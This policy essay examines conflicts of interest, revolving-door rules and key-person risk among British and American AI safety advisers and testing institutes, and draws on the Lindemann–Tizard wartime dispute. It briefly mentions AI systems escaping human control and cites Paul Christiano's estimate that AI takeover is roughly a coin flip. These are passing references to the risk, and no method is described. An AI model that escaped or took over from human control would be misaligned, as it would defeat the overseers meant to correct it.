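When Ian Hogarth took over the British taskforce in June 2023, he held shares in four companies within its scope: Anthropic, Stability AI, Conjecture and Lakera. According to DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, he sold his shares in all of them except Stability AI, and arranged not to profit personally from that one. He sold the shares at their value when he became chair, so he could not profit from anything that happened afterwards, including his own decisions. He remained a partner at the investment firm Plural, but agreed to stay out of its decisions about companies within AISI's scope.

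Matt Clifford's terms were looser. He owned shares directly in 43 companies, according to *Starmer's top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt*, an investigation by the newsletter Democracy for Sale. As Keir Starmer's adviser, he agreed to try to sell his stake in only one of them, the AI firm Faculty. The UK government let him keep his other AI holdings if he made no new AI investments and did not change the size of existing ones without permission. He also had to stay out of all public procurement decisions.

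The difference was partly justified, since Hogarth led the team that would test Anthropic, while Clifford advised on the whole industry. But recusal, which means staying out of a decision, works best when the decision is about one company. Clifford had to withdraw from any matter in which he had a financial interest, yet his job was to help the British AI industry grow, and almost anything that did so could raise the value of some of his shares. If he had applied the rule strictly, he could hardly have done the job. Nobody has shown that he recommended anything to help his investments, and an adviser without shares might well have written a similar plan.

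Clifford's public register of interests omitted his seat on the advisory board of Hakluyt Capital, a £40 million fund that invests in AI companies. He held the seat in 2024 while he was writing the AI Opportunities Action Plan. When Democracy for Sale asked about the omission, DSIT replied that he had left the board. The fund's website still listed him, and the fund then said he had stepped down only the week before. Clifford said the role was unpaid and that he had not attended any meetings.

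The register also omitted Clifford's interest in Accurx, a health technology firm. His company Entrepreneur First held a stake of about 12% in it for him and other investors. Accurx had earned at least £27 million from the National Health Service in four years. Clifford said he had never worked on any health policy that affected the firm. DSIT said he had declared all his relevant interests to the department, so officials seem mainly at fault for what they chose to publish.

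The rules on declaring interests conflicted. The code of conduct that DSIT applied to Clifford requires people to declare relevant interests publicly. But he was a direct ministerial appointee, and UK government policy is for such appointees to declare their interests in confidence. Registers can also be out of date. In January 2026, the *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2026) of ARIA, the research funding agency that Clifford chaired, still listed him as the prime minister's adviser, more than five months after he left that role.

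### Sacks's waivers

American law looks stricter, but it allows exceptions. Section 208 of the federal criminal code bars officials from taking part in a particular government matter that would affect their own finances. The ban covers special government employees such as David Sacks, President Trump's AI and crypto czar. The official responsible for the appointment can waive the ban in writing after deciding that the financial interest is too small to be likely to affect the person's work.

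Sacks received a waiver in March 2025 for "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry", according to The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar*. He could therefore help write rules for the whole cryptocurrency industry, but that wording would not cover a contract with one company he owned. The White House also waived restrictions on his AI investments, according to Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2025). He sold his holdings in Amazon, Meta and xAI, but he and his firm, Craft Ventures, kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, Michigan Public (2025) reported. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" that lacked rigorous, objective analysis.

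Temporary advisers had received waivers before. President Biden's COVID adviser Andrew Slavitt had one that named his Town Hall Ventures investment funds, but he could not take part in matters where those companies were a party or represented one, according to a White House list of waivers (2023). The legal limits on Sacks's cryptocurrency waiver were similar. His case differed mostly in scale, because he had hundreds of investments in the industries he oversaw. Outsiders could not check the claims in the waiver about these investments because his financial disclosure form was not public, according to a letter from the Senate Banking Committee.

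In September 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren and other members of Congress began investigating whether Sacks had worked more than the 130 days a year allowed for a temporary government employee. Any day on which such an employee is paid or does more than trivial work counts towards the limit, according to a letter from Warren's office. Temporary employees are limited in this way because they follow looser ethics rules, and may even take private pay for the time they spend on government work. The investigation did not itself show that Sacks had exceeded the limit. He resigned in March 2026 and now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, according to *AI Villains and the Trump Administration*, a profile by the campaign group Revolving Door Project.

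It is hard to say whether his investments changed his advice. Trump had promised during his campaign to repeal Biden's AI order, so he would probably have chosen an adviser who disliked regulation anyway. The rule exists because when an adviser's beliefs and investments both favor the same policy, nobody can tell which led to the advice.

### Jobs after office

An adviser may also treat a company leniently in the hope of working there later. The UK government's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* cover civil servants and special advisers who take outside jobs. The table shows the rules for civil servants.

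| Level | Rules last for | Who must apply | Who decides | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent secretaries and directors general | Two years | Anyone taking a new job | Prime minister, advised by the Civil Service Commission | Usually the Commission's advice |
| Directors and deputy directors | Two years | Those whose work raises a listed concern, such as official dealings with the new employer | Department | A summary of the advice and any restrictions |
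| Lower grades | Normally one year | As for directors | Department | Usually nothing |

The government can make someone wait up to two years before taking a job, or let them take it but forbid them to lobby their former colleagues. People at the top level normally face a two-year lobbying ban. An AISI researcher who wanted to join a company whose model they had tested would have to apply for permission, because they would have dealt with that company officially and might have seen its rivals' secrets. If the researcher was below the senior grades, outsiders would probably never learn what the department decided.

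The committee that advised on these cases closed in October 2025. According to the Institute for Government, its work passed to the Civil Service Commission and, for former ministers, to the independent adviser on ministerial standards. In April 2026 the Commission began its first audit of how departments apply the rules below the level of director general, according to Markson (2026), in *Civil Service Commission launches review of revolving-doors rules*.

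The Ethics and Integrity Commission, a government watchdog, pointed out in a July 2026 report that there is no meaningful penalty for breaking the rules (covered in Allott, 2026, *Cabinet Office 'should explore sanctions' for breaches of Business Appointment Rules*). It recommended exploring sanctions, including against employers, and publishing a register of serious breaches. It also warned that harsher rules could put talented people off government work. The effect on AISI would be strong, because it already pays far less than the companies, and a two-year wait would make its jobs even less attractive.

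The rules apparently did not cover Clifford's work as the prime minister's adviser, because direct appointees are office holders, not civil servants. His own terms restricted him for only ten weeks after he left, until early October 2025, mostly to stop him from giving investment advice to Entrepreneur First and AI companies in its portfolio. A director general who left on the same day would normally have been barred from lobbying the government until the end of July 2027.

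On 2 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Clifford would lead its work with governments outside North America. The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic* quoted him as saying that no single actor should make the decisions that will shape AI's impact. Tom Brake, who runs the campaign group Unlock Democracy, told the Greek news site Dnews that a private company gained a huge advantage when someone brought it inside knowledge of government AI policy. The same report listed others who had moved from government to AI companies, including former prime minister Rishi Sunak, who advises Microsoft and Anthropic, and former chancellor George Osborne, who joined OpenAI.

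Clifford also planned to keep chairing the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on research, much of it involving AI. Officials had known about his new job since 31 July and had agreed safeguards with him in August. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, the chair of the Commons science committee, called the arrangement a "clear conflict of interest" in a letter. Clifford decided to resign two days later.

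McDonald (2026), the science minister's reply to Onwurah, said that Clifford would stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor. During that time ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic, and had to report to the department every two weeks on how it was using the safeguards. Onwurah had also asked whether any conflict was too serious for recusal to solve. McDonald did not answer this directly, but asked his officials to consider stronger procedures.

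As The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* pointed out, nobody had accused Clifford of impropriety, and there was no evidence of any. But under the UK government's guidance for civil servants, *Declaration and management of outside interests* (2024), the appearance of bias can also be a conflict of interest. By that standard, the August safeguards were inadequate even if everyone followed them, because the public first learned of the arrangement from Anthropic's announcement.

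The United States restricts what former officials do in a new job more than which jobs they may take. A federal criminal law permanently bars them from representing anyone before the government on a specific case, such as a contract, that they worked on personally. Senior officials must also wait at least a year before lobbying their old agency. The permanent ban doesn't cover general policy, so a former White House adviser could immediately join an AI company and help it plan its response to rules the adviser had written.

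### A government adviser on OpenAI's board

Paul Christiano kept his government post when he took a role at an AI company. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, appointed him to its board and to the committee that oversees safety and security across the company. The Foundation said he was still a senior technical adviser at CAISI, the American testing institute. According to its announcement, he also became a non-voting observer on the company's own board, though Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) described him as joining that board.

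Section 208 applies even if Christiano owns no OpenAI shares, because it treats an organisation's financial interests as an official's own if the official is one of its directors. He therefore has to stay out of government decisions that would affect the Foundation financially. The Foundation said he would recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal from all evaluations is important because test results on Anthropic's or Google's unreleased models would be valuable to OpenAI.

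It is less clear what Christiano can still do for the government. If the institute wrote a standard for every developer, it would affect OpenAI too, and the Foundation did not say whether this would count as an OpenAI matter. He also still knows what he learned before September about other companies' models. The government has not published an account of his role, so the public has to rely on OpenAI's side for the terms meant to keep him independent of the company.

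His public statements since then do not suggest that he has become an advocate for the company. In lectures released by Christiano and Wiblin, speaking only for himself, he argued that AI developers should probably slow down now. But his case still worries critics, and Financial News (2026) reported suspicions that AI companies recruit people from government and universities to influence regulation. The appointment also benefits OpenAI's safety committee, which gains someone who understands the tests and is willing to criticise the industry.

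### Do testers hold back to keep their access?

Even a tester who owns no shares in an AI company and doesn't want a job there needs the company's cooperation. AISI could lose early access to models if it embarrassed a developer, so it has a reason to report problems privately and describe them mildly in public. Anthropic withheld a model from AISI in 2026, but AISI says everyone else outside the United States was also denied it, so this is not evidence that the company was punishing AISI for its findings.

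AISI is closer to AI companies because it also helps them. On 30 November Andy Burnham offered its expertise to AI companies to "support them with independent evaluation", in the words of 10 Downing Street. Developers are more likely to give testers access if they get something useful in return, and privately fixing a weakness may protect the public better than a critical report. But this arrangement also means that outsiders usually see only what both sides are willing to publish.

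In their letter to Burnham, AISI's directors warned that companies' current safety methods might not be enough, which is some evidence of their independence. But the heads of the leading companies were giving similar warnings, so the directors risked little by agreeing with them. Publishing a damaging result about one company's new product against its wishes would be a much harder test of their independence.

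Researchers could look for bias by comparing AISI's reports on models that anyone can download with its reports on models it can access only with the developer's permission. If AISI consistently described similar weaknesses more gently in the second group, its dependence on developers for access would be a likely cause. For a fair comparison, researchers would need AISI's unpublished drafts and test results.

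### Catastrophe, present harms and growth

Some critics think a small network of people worried about catastrophe steered British policy away from harms that AI is already causing, such as discrimination and fake sexual images. The network does exist. GovAI, which Jade Leung co-founded, still listed her as an affiliate while she was advising the prime minister. According to Clifford's register, a family member was a research scholar at GovAI and had been seconded to DSIT.

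When Hogarth asked for recruits in June 2023, someone copied his appeal to the Effective Altruism Forum, which is popular with people who see extreme risks from AI as one of the world's most important problems. The post, *UK Foundation Model Task Force Expression of Interest*, noted approvingly that Hogarth seemed to take such risks seriously. But the person who posted it had no connection to Hogarth, and Hogarth had appealed to AI specialists in general as well as safety researchers.

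The taskforce's first advisory board is stronger evidence of a narrow outlook. Three of its seven members were security officials and none came from a trade union, a consumer group or a civil rights organisation, so it was better prepared to discuss biological weapons than unfair hiring algorithms.

The defenders have a good answer on the best-known change of priorities, when bias was dropped from AISI's focus in 2025. A minister, Peter Kyle, made that decision, and the fraud and child sexual abuse that he told AISI to work on are present harms too. If people worried about catastrophe had controlled the government, Britain would probably have passed its promised law on the most powerful models by now. AI-assisted cyberattacks, which once sounded speculative, had become an ordinary problem for ministers by November 2026.

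Shared assumptions can still be a problem when the evidence is thin. Christiano thinks the chance of AI systems taking over would be "something like a coin flip" if companies built them as fast and as easily as they could. He also said that any such number is a subjective opinion, because there are no comparable events to calculate it from. Similar estimates from five experts who trained together and read the same papers give a prime minister much weaker confirmation than five independent opinions would. The experts may all be right, but the leader should also ask someone who disagrees with them.

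Other critics make the opposite complaint, that advisers close to industry put growth ahead of safety. They can point to Clifford's brief as Starmer's adviser, which did not mention risk, and to Sacks's efforts to remove obstacles for American companies. openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI* (2026) argued that British start-ups would now have to compete against a lobbyist who was supposed to champion them against American dominance.

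Clifford's defenders can reply that elected ministers wanted growth and hired him to deliver it. He also helped set up both the taskforce that became AISI and the 2023 safety summit. His career fits both criticisms, which suggests that neither explains it very well. Governments gave him different jobs at different times, and he did what each job required.

The two complaints can overlap, because a company may benefit from warnings that its technology is dangerously powerful. Darren Jones, the former Cabinet Office minister, wrote in September 2026 that some people dismissed talk of human extinction as "marketing hype" ahead of AI companies' public share sales, LBC reported. An adviser from outside the industry might be quicker to suspect such a motive.

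But people without industry experience may be unable to check what companies tell them. If a developer blames a failed test on a faulty setup, someone who has trained large models is much more likely to know whether that is plausible. When Chris Fall replaced Collin Burns, the former Anthropic researcher, as head of CAISI, the center avoided one possible bias but got a leader less able to challenge the companies.

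It seems better to hire people with ties to AI companies and remove their financial interests, as DSIT did with Hogarth, than to exclude them. An institute can also assign former employees of one company to test another company's models, and ask researchers who have never worked in the industry to review the results. Dividing the work this way is harder at the top, where a prime minister may have just one adviser.

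### What legislatures and the public can see

Ministers answer to Parliament for what AISI does. Its officials can give evidence to committees, but under government guidance civil servants speak for their ministers and should not reveal their private advice to them. A committee can therefore learn from AISI's director how a test worked, but probably not whether the director wanted a law that the minister rejected. MPs can invite outside appointees such as Hogarth directly, but those appointees also have to keep government information confidential.

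Divided responsibilities can make it harder to get a complete answer. Onwurah sent Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, a single letter with questions about AI safety and ARIA. McDonald answered the part about ARIA and left the rest to Narayan.

De Zoete and Burnikell's letter is public because Burnham asked AISI to publish it. No law required him to, and he could keep the next one private. The Ethics and Integrity Commission's proposals cover advisers' outside contacts rather than the advice they give. Lobbyists would have to register their contacts with senior government advisers, including unpaid ones, and departments would have to publish special advisers' meetings with outside organisations. The public could then see which AI companies had spoken to the prime minister's adviser. *The lobbying review* (2026), by the anti-corruption group Spotlight on Corruption, urged the government to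 carry out the recommendations as quickly as possible.

Britain's Freedom of Information Act covers AISI because it is part of a government department. But officials can often refuse to release policy advice, companies' commercial secrets or information that affects national security, and most of AISI's important work falls into these categories. They can also refuse to send material that is already available elsewhere. The UK government did this when someone asked for Clifford's declaration of interests, and pointed to the published version, which is reasonable only if that version is complete. The Act does not cover ARIA.

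In the United States, Congress can question Senate-confirmed officials, such as Michael Kratsios, much more easily than the president's personal staff. Presidents of both parties have resisted letting their closest advisers testify. The freedom of information law similarly covers NIST and its testing institute, with exceptions for trade secrets and internal advice, but not the president's immediate staff, whose records normally stay closed for at least five years after the president leaves office. If the institute's senior officials move to the White House, some of their advice could become harder for the public to obtain, depending on which office keeps the records. Sacks has moved to a more open role as co-chair of a federal advisory council. Such councils normally have to hold open meetings and make their papers available.

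## What is lost when policy depends on a few people?

A prime minister who relies on one expert may be harmed if that expert leaves, or is wrong when nobody else is in a position to say so. For any organisation that depends on one person, this is called key-person risk. Departures are easier to study than bad advice, because governments record when people leave and researchers can measure what happens next. Bad advice often stays secret for decades, so one of the best-known examples is still a quarrel between two British scientists in the Second World War.

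### What leaves with the expert

Much of what an expert knows is not in the reports they leave to a successor. Someone who has tested AI models for three years may know that one developer tends to quote its best result rather than its typical one, or that an alarming finding two years ago came from a faulty test. People seldom write such things down, partly because a leak would be embarrassing.

Trust between testers and company staff is also personal. An engineer at a developer may call a government tester about a worrying result before the company's lawyers have approved a formal notice, because the tester has kept confidences before. A tester's replacement has to earn that trust again. Losing it matters more to a safety institute than to a regulator, which can demand the documents anyway.

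Security clearance is granted to individuals, so a successor from outside government may wait months to read the most secret evidence. Losing a respected scientist can also make it harder to recruit and keep others, because researchers often choose a job for the colleagues they will have.

An adviser's access to the leader is the hardest thing to replace, and economists have estimated what similar access is worth to lobbyists in Washington. *Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that lobbyists who had once worked for a senator lost 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. The average loss was $177,000, and revenue had not recovered after several years, according to LSE's *Putting a price on the value of Washington political connections*. The lobbyists still knew as much about law and politics, so the drop is a fair measure of what access to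 one politician was worth.

In that study, the politician left and the lobbyist stayed, as an adviser does when a prime minister resigns. The lobbyists still kept about three-quarters of their revenue because they had other contacts and skills to sell. A personal adviser serves only one politician, and would probably lose a larger share of their usefulness.

### What an empty post costs

The best data on vacancies come from the United States, where the president nominates the heads of most agencies and the Senate must confirm them. At any time, at least 30% of the leadership jobs in Cabinet departments have no confirmed holder, according to the Center for Presidential Transition's *Recent Academic Research Confirms Detrimental Effects of Leadership Vacancies* (2024). An acting official usually fills in.

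*Measuring the Impact of Appointee Vacancies on US Federal Agency Performance* (Richardson, Piper and Lewis, 2025) uses a 2020 survey in which nearly 1,400 senior federal officials rated how well agencies, mostly ones they worked with, carried out their missions. The paper combines these ratings into scores for 142 agencies. It also counts how long each agency's top post, or the nearest post above it, had lacked a confirmed holder since President Trump took office in January 2017. The average was 18 months out of a possible 42.

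Each 12 months of vacancy was associated with a score 0.14 to 0.17 lower, about a fifth of the standard deviation across agencies. The fall was steepest early in a vacancy and faded later. Among agencies with equally long vacancies, those that had had more leaders scored slightly higher, so the gap between leaders seems to do more harm than the change itself.

This is a correlation, however. A president who cares little about an agency may leave its top job empty and also neglect it in other ways. Richardson and colleagues controlled for the president's priorities, the agency's political leaning and the skill of its staff, but they could not control for everything. Only about 9% of invited officials completed the survey. An earlier paper by two of the three, Piper and Lewis (2022), found that agencies with vacancies of three or four years scored about one standard deviation lower than those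 with steady confirmed leadership.

A capable acting leader may achieve less than a permanent one. Kathleen McGettigan, an experienced career official, ran the US federal personnel office for the first half of 2021. The office had a long backlog of retirement claims because its staff processed them by hand. Automating the work would take years and require the cooperation of hundreds of agencies. McGettigan could not expect to finish it, her staff knew that the next director might want a different solution, and outsiders had little reason to commit money until they knew who that would be. The American AI testing institute still had an acting head in November 2026, and a leader in that position would have similar trouble persuading a company to sign a long agreement on access to its models.

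According to O'Connell, a scholar of administrative law, stand-ins generally harm an agency's performance and accountability, but some bring expertise it needs. When nobody stands in, the agency doesn't get even that expertise. No one appears to have acted as the British prime minister's AI adviser after Jade Leung left, so a study of agencies with acting heads may understate the harm of leaving her post empty.

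A change of government can remove many people at once. *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) studied this in Brazilian towns, where a new mayor's party often replaces local staff. It compared towns where a new party had narrowly won the election with towns where it had narrowly lost. Luck largely decides very close elections, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. A companion paper by Akhtari and colleagues, *Political Turnover and Bureaucratic Disruption*, found that the share of new municipal employees was 11 percentage points higher after a change of party.

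Pupils' test scores were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower in schools run by the town, enough to move an average pupil down two or three places in a hundred. Schools in the same towns but outside the mayor's control showed no such effect. This is good evidence that replacing staff caused the lower scores, since other effects of a new mayor would probably have reached those schools too. *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services* (Gallegos, 2023) reproduced the main results with only minor differences.

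The loss was small, but a school system has thousands of teachers, and most of them stayed. A government may have only two or three people who can explain a model's test results to its leader. It cannot lose a similarly small proportion of them, because even one departure removes at least a third of the group.

### How much do extra people help?

A simple calculation shows how much having more experts protects a government. The figures are assumptions chosen to illustrate how the risk works, not estimates for any country. Each expert has a 0.3 chance of leaving in a given year, independently of the others. There is also a separate 0.2 chance that a change of government removes all of them.

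Assume there is a 20% chance of a change that removes every expert, and that each expert otherwise has an independent 30% chance of leaving. A government with one expert then has a 44% chance of being left with none (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3). With three experts, the chance that all of them leave independently is 2.7% (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3), so the total falls to about 22% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.027).

| Number of experts | Chance of losing all of them in a year | Chance of losing at least one |
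|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 44% |
| 2 | 27% | 61% |
| 3 | 22% | 73% |
| 5 | 20% | 87% |

Hiring a second expert greatly reduces the risk of losing everyone, but hiring a fifth barely changes it. The risk cannot fall below 20% however many experts the government hires, because they all share the danger from a change of government. With three experts, adding a fourth would cut the risk by only about one and a half percentage points, to 21%, while halving the danger from a change of government would cut it to 12%.

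The right-hand column applies if the experts cannot do one another's work, for example because one understands cyberattacks, another biology and the third how AI systems might escape human control. The government then has a 73% chance that year of losing expertise it cannot replace, so three specialists can be more fragile in this respect than one generalist.

The assumed 0.3 chance of leaving each year implies an average stay of a little over three years. The average US presidential appointee serves two to three years, according to earlier research cited by Richardson and colleagues. None of the three people who served as AI advisers to British prime ministers between 2023 and 2026 lasted two years, but Ian Hogarth has chaired AISI and the taskforce before it for more than three.

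The 0.2 combines the chance that power changes hands with the chance that the new leader removes everyone. Britain had new prime ministers in 2024 and 2026, but most of its AI officials stayed through both changes. Departures are also less independent in practice than in the calculation. An AI company may hire several members of a team together, or a pay freeze may lead them all to look for other jobs. Either would make relying on three experts less safe than the table shows.

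A double post like Leung's makes it more likely that both jobs will fall vacant within a year, because one departure empties both. Under the same assumptions, the chance is 44% if one person holds both jobs and 27% if a different person holds each. However, a double post makes it less likely that at least one job will fall vacant, with a chance of 44% instead of 61%.

Losing the prime minister's adviser and the institute's technical chief at once is worse than losing them at different times, because whoever stays can normally keep explaining the institute's results and tell the prime minister which candidates for the vacant job are good. The government lost that cover when the Cabinet Office announced that Leung would give up both full-time jobs, although her new part-time roles kept some of her knowledge available. The government also had to choose between finding another person able to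 do both jobs and running two searches at the same time.

### Lindemann and Tizard

Involving more people is also supposed to help catch mistakes. The standard warning about a leader who listens to only one scientist comes from C. P. Snow, a novelist and former chemist who had recruited scientists for Britain's war effort. In *Godkin Lecture Series at Harvard University; Lecture #1*, Snow (1960) began the story of Frederick Lindemann and Henry Tizard, who had met in Berlin in 1908 and become friends. He published the story the next year in *Science and Government*.

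Tizard and Lindemann fell out over air defence. From 1935 Tizard fought to make radar the basis of Britain's defence against bombers. Lindemann preferred other devices, including infra-red beams and aerial mines, but the other members of the air defence committee overruled him. He took his complaints to Winston Churchill, a friend since 1921. In a letter to Lindemann, *Lindemann clashes with the Air Defence Research Committee*, Tizard protested that Churchill had then attacked the committee in writing without first asking for Tizard's side. According to the International Churchill Society, the committee eventually dissolved itself and re-formed without Lindemann.

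A group of experts can silence a dissenter as effectively as a single adviser can. The committee was right about radar, and it had resisted Lindemann, a forceful member with a powerful friend, but it settled the argument by getting rid of him. If he had been right, his colleagues would have lost the one member who could tell them so.

When Churchill became prime minister in 1940, Lindemann came into government with him, and Tizard soon had no job. The government sent Tizard on a mission to the United States, which he described in his diary as a way of getting rid of a nuisance, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Snow Continues Parable of Government Policy* (1960). The mission proved valuable because it gave American scientists Britain's military research more than a year before their country entered the war. But Tizard's standing had collapsed, even though his scientific judgement was no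 worse than in the 1930s.

In 1942 Lindemann, by then Lord Cherwell, sent ministers a paper on bombing Germany. According to Snow, whose account Jardine (2012) retells in *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, the paper claimed that Britain could destroy half the houses in Germany's larger towns within about eighteen months if it concentrated on making and using bombers. Tizard checked the figures and concluded that the estimate was five times too high. Snow said everyone agreed that destruction on the scale Tizard estimated would not justify making bombing the centre of Britain's strategy. The government went ahead, and a survey after the war found that Lindemann's estimate had been ten times too high.

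The physicist Patrick Blackett, who had also disputed the figures, later called the offensive "an expensive failure". By his count, about 500,000 Germans and 160,000 British and American airmen died in it. He wondered whether he and Tizard could have changed the decision if they had been more persuasive. Snow concluded that when one scientist holds power alone among non-scientists, "it is dangerous whoever he is."

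### What later writers corrected

Snow was not neutral about Tizard. He told his audience that they had been friends and that Tizard's sons had given him their father's papers. Robert Watson-Watt, a pioneer of radar, disputed Snow's argument and most of his facts in 1961, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Radar Inventor Blasts Snow's Godkin Thesis On Tizard, Lindemann*. One of Snow's boldest claims was that Britain would never have developed radar, and would have lost the war, if Churchill had come to power earlier.

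Langworth's *Frederick Lindemann* points out that Lindemann's memorandum on bombing reinforced a decision ministers had already made. The air staff drew up the policy of bombing whole urban areas in late 1941, and the War Cabinet approved it in February 1942. The memorandum is dated 30 March. The scientists were arguing about his statistics, and about whether new bombers should attack Germany or hunt the submarines that were sinking Allied ships. Churchill gave Germany only a slight priority, and by the end of 1943 the aircraft assigned to the sea had driven the submarines from the approaches to Britain.

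Churchill had other scientific advisers besides Lindemann, who had himself brought several of his critics, including Tizard, to Churchill's attention. Lindemann also helped develop H2S, a radar that let aircraft map the ground below and find surfaced submarines. Langworth defends Churchill, but his main correction rests on dates, which are easier to check than Snow's judgement of character.

Lindemann's estimate was ten times too high, and it strengthened the case for the bombing offensive even though his critics told the government that it was far too high. But the bombing might have gone ahead even if Churchill had accepted Tizard's arithmetic. Stalin was demanding a second front against Germany, the British public wanted retaliation for German air raids, and bombing was the only way Churchill could offer either at the time. Jardine sides with Snow on the numbers but acknowledges that the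 debate continues.

The corrected story is a better guide to present-day advice than Snow's, because it shows that having other experts is not enough. Suppose, again for illustration, that each of three advisers gets one technical question in ten wrong, independently of the others. When one of them is wrong, there is a 99% chance that at least one of the other two is right and could object. Churchill had experts who objected, but a leader who cannot follow the argument has to choose between experts by some other means, such as how long each has been a friend.

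The 99% figure also depends on the advisers' mistakes being independent. Three experts who relied on the same developer's account of its internal research could all be wrong, just as a change of government could remove all three. AISI's directors had to rely on company figures for much of their warning about AI that helps to build AI. A second reader could have checked their reasoning, but not whether the figures were true.

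### The case for a small circle

Radar, the other half of Snow's story, is evidence in favour of relying on a few people. According to an article quoted by Naughton in *The culture crosser*, Snow credited radar's success to a small group of scientific advisers who worked in great secrecy with the Air Ministry. A large public inquiry into air defence in 1935 would have been slower and might have revealed to Germany what Britain was building.

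Relying on a small group that can keep secrets has advantages in AI policy. A developer may let three government specialists examine an unreleased model but refuse to show it to a panel of sixty, since each extra person could leak information about it. A small group can also produce a single plan. One adviser can weigh the danger of a cyberattack against the harm from delaying a useful product and make a definite recommendation. A committee may include a paragraph to satisfy each member, or split, as Canada's AI task force did over regulation.

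The strongest argument for a small circle is that leaders will have one anyway. Toulmin (1962), in *Scientist-Overlord*, agreed that Lindemann's judgement on strategy was poor, but pointed out that he had power because Churchill listened to him, not because of any constitutional rule. No scientific committee could have stopped Churchill from consulting Lindemann, just as the head of the army cannot stop a prime minister from appointing a personal military adviser. Toulmin thought Churchill's failure to recognise the advice as bad was more tragic than the advice itself.

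Toulmin thought there was a strong case for a standing body to give collective scientific advice, but that relying on it completely would be risky and a leader should sometimes consult a trusted individual instead. An expert committee's report does no good if the prime minister cannot understand it or never reads it. Churchill valued Lindemann in large part for his gift for explaining complicated science in terms anyone could understand.

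A leader who trusts an adviser need not always follow the advice. Churchill's private secretary, Jock Colville, quoted by Langworth, wrote that Churchill was never persuaded merely because he liked and respected the person making a case. Colville was close to Churchill and may have been generous to him. Even so, a leader can question a trusted adviser more frankly than he or she could question a committee of near strangers, and an adviser who is sure of the leader's confidence can more safely bring bad news.

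Whether these advantages justify the risk depends on the decision. For an urgent warning about a model due out in three weeks, one trusted person would be much better than a committee that took a month, and the harm from a false warning would be a late product launch. The bombing estimate, by contrast, concerned an eighteen-month campaign that would use up a large share of Britain's aircraft, so spending two weeks on an independent check of the arithmetic would have done little harm.

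Some decisions about AI are urgent, such as whether to telephone a developer tonight. Others can wait for a second opinion, such as whether to write a law, what an institute should test for the next three years, and how much computing power to buy. The danger is that an adviser who has been right about three urgent warnings will seem to a leader the best person to ask about the law as well, although that question needs different knowledge and there is plenty of time to ask someone else.

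## Which arrangements keep expert advice going when people change?

A government that relies on a few experts can prepare to lose some of them. It can protect their organisation by law, give them terms that outlast an election, or arrange for someone to fill a vacant post. Science advisers have lost their jobs, budgets and access many times since the 1950s, so there is a long record of which protections worked.

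### Law, money and habit

President Eisenhower brought the President's Science Advisory Committee into the White House in 1957, soon after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. Most of its members were university and industry scientists who served part-time. The president's science adviser chaired the committee and from 1962 also directed a small Office of Science and Technology, an early case of one person holding both posts.

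Some of the members embarrassed Richard Nixon. The physicist Richard Garwin, for example, testified to Congress against a supersonic airliner that Nixon wanted the government to fund. After his re-election, Nixon accepted the members' routine resignation letters and did not replace them. He closed the office later in 1973 and gave the adviser's duties to the director of the National Science Foundation, who already had a full-time job outside the White House.

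Nixon could end the committee without Congress because no law had established it. In 1976 Congress passed a law creating the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), with a director whom the Senate must confirm. Every president since has kept the office, but the law couldn't make President Trump choose a director, and he left the post empty for nearly two years from January 2017. Michael Kratsios, who now runs OSTP, led it in practice while still a deputy.

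The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had better legal protection than OSTP. Congress created it by statute in 1972 to study new technologies for its own members. Its board had equal numbers from each party, and its director served a six-year term. In 1995 a new Republican majority ended OTA's funding, which saved about $22 million a year, and the office closed that September. The majority did not have to repeal the statute to do this. The statute is still in force, but later attempts to restore the funding have failed.

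Britain's post of chief scientific adviser has survived by convention since Solly Zuckerman became the first to hold it in 1964. No act of Parliament requires a prime minister to have one. The post lasted because it cost little and because successive leaders needed it, for example during the foot-and-mouth epidemic of 2001 and during COVID. It has been weak at times. After Alan Cottrell left in 1974, the government downgraded the job, and for several years a scientist in the Cabinet Office's policy staff did much of the work.

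Habit also does more to keep a body in existence than to keep it influential. Ball recounts that the Government Digital Service did well in its early years because the Cabinet Office's backing let it push reluctant departments to cooperate. Andy Burnham kept the service in 2026 but put it in the culture department, which has much less influence.

AISI has funding and three years of established practice, but no law establishes it. Its American counterpart (called CAISI until September 2026) also has no law behind it and has much less money, yet it has survived the arrival of a hostile president. The post of prime minister's AI adviser has none of these protections and has fallen vacant three times since July 2024.

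### The American bills

Jay Obernolte, the Republican who leads the effort to put CAISI into law, told a House hearing in January 2026 that it would be "unhealthy" for every administration to "spin up a brand-new agency", according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Kratsios supported him but wanted CAISI to concentrate on standards, while Obernolte had praised its testing. A law has to define an institute's purpose, which can be harder to agree on than whether the institute should exist.

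Senators Maria Cantwell, Todd Young, John Hickenlooper and Marsha Blackburn, two from each party, introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act on 26 February. The bill would make CAISI permanent and expand the government's power to hire technical experts, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. A Senate committee approved an earlier version in 2024, but it never became law.

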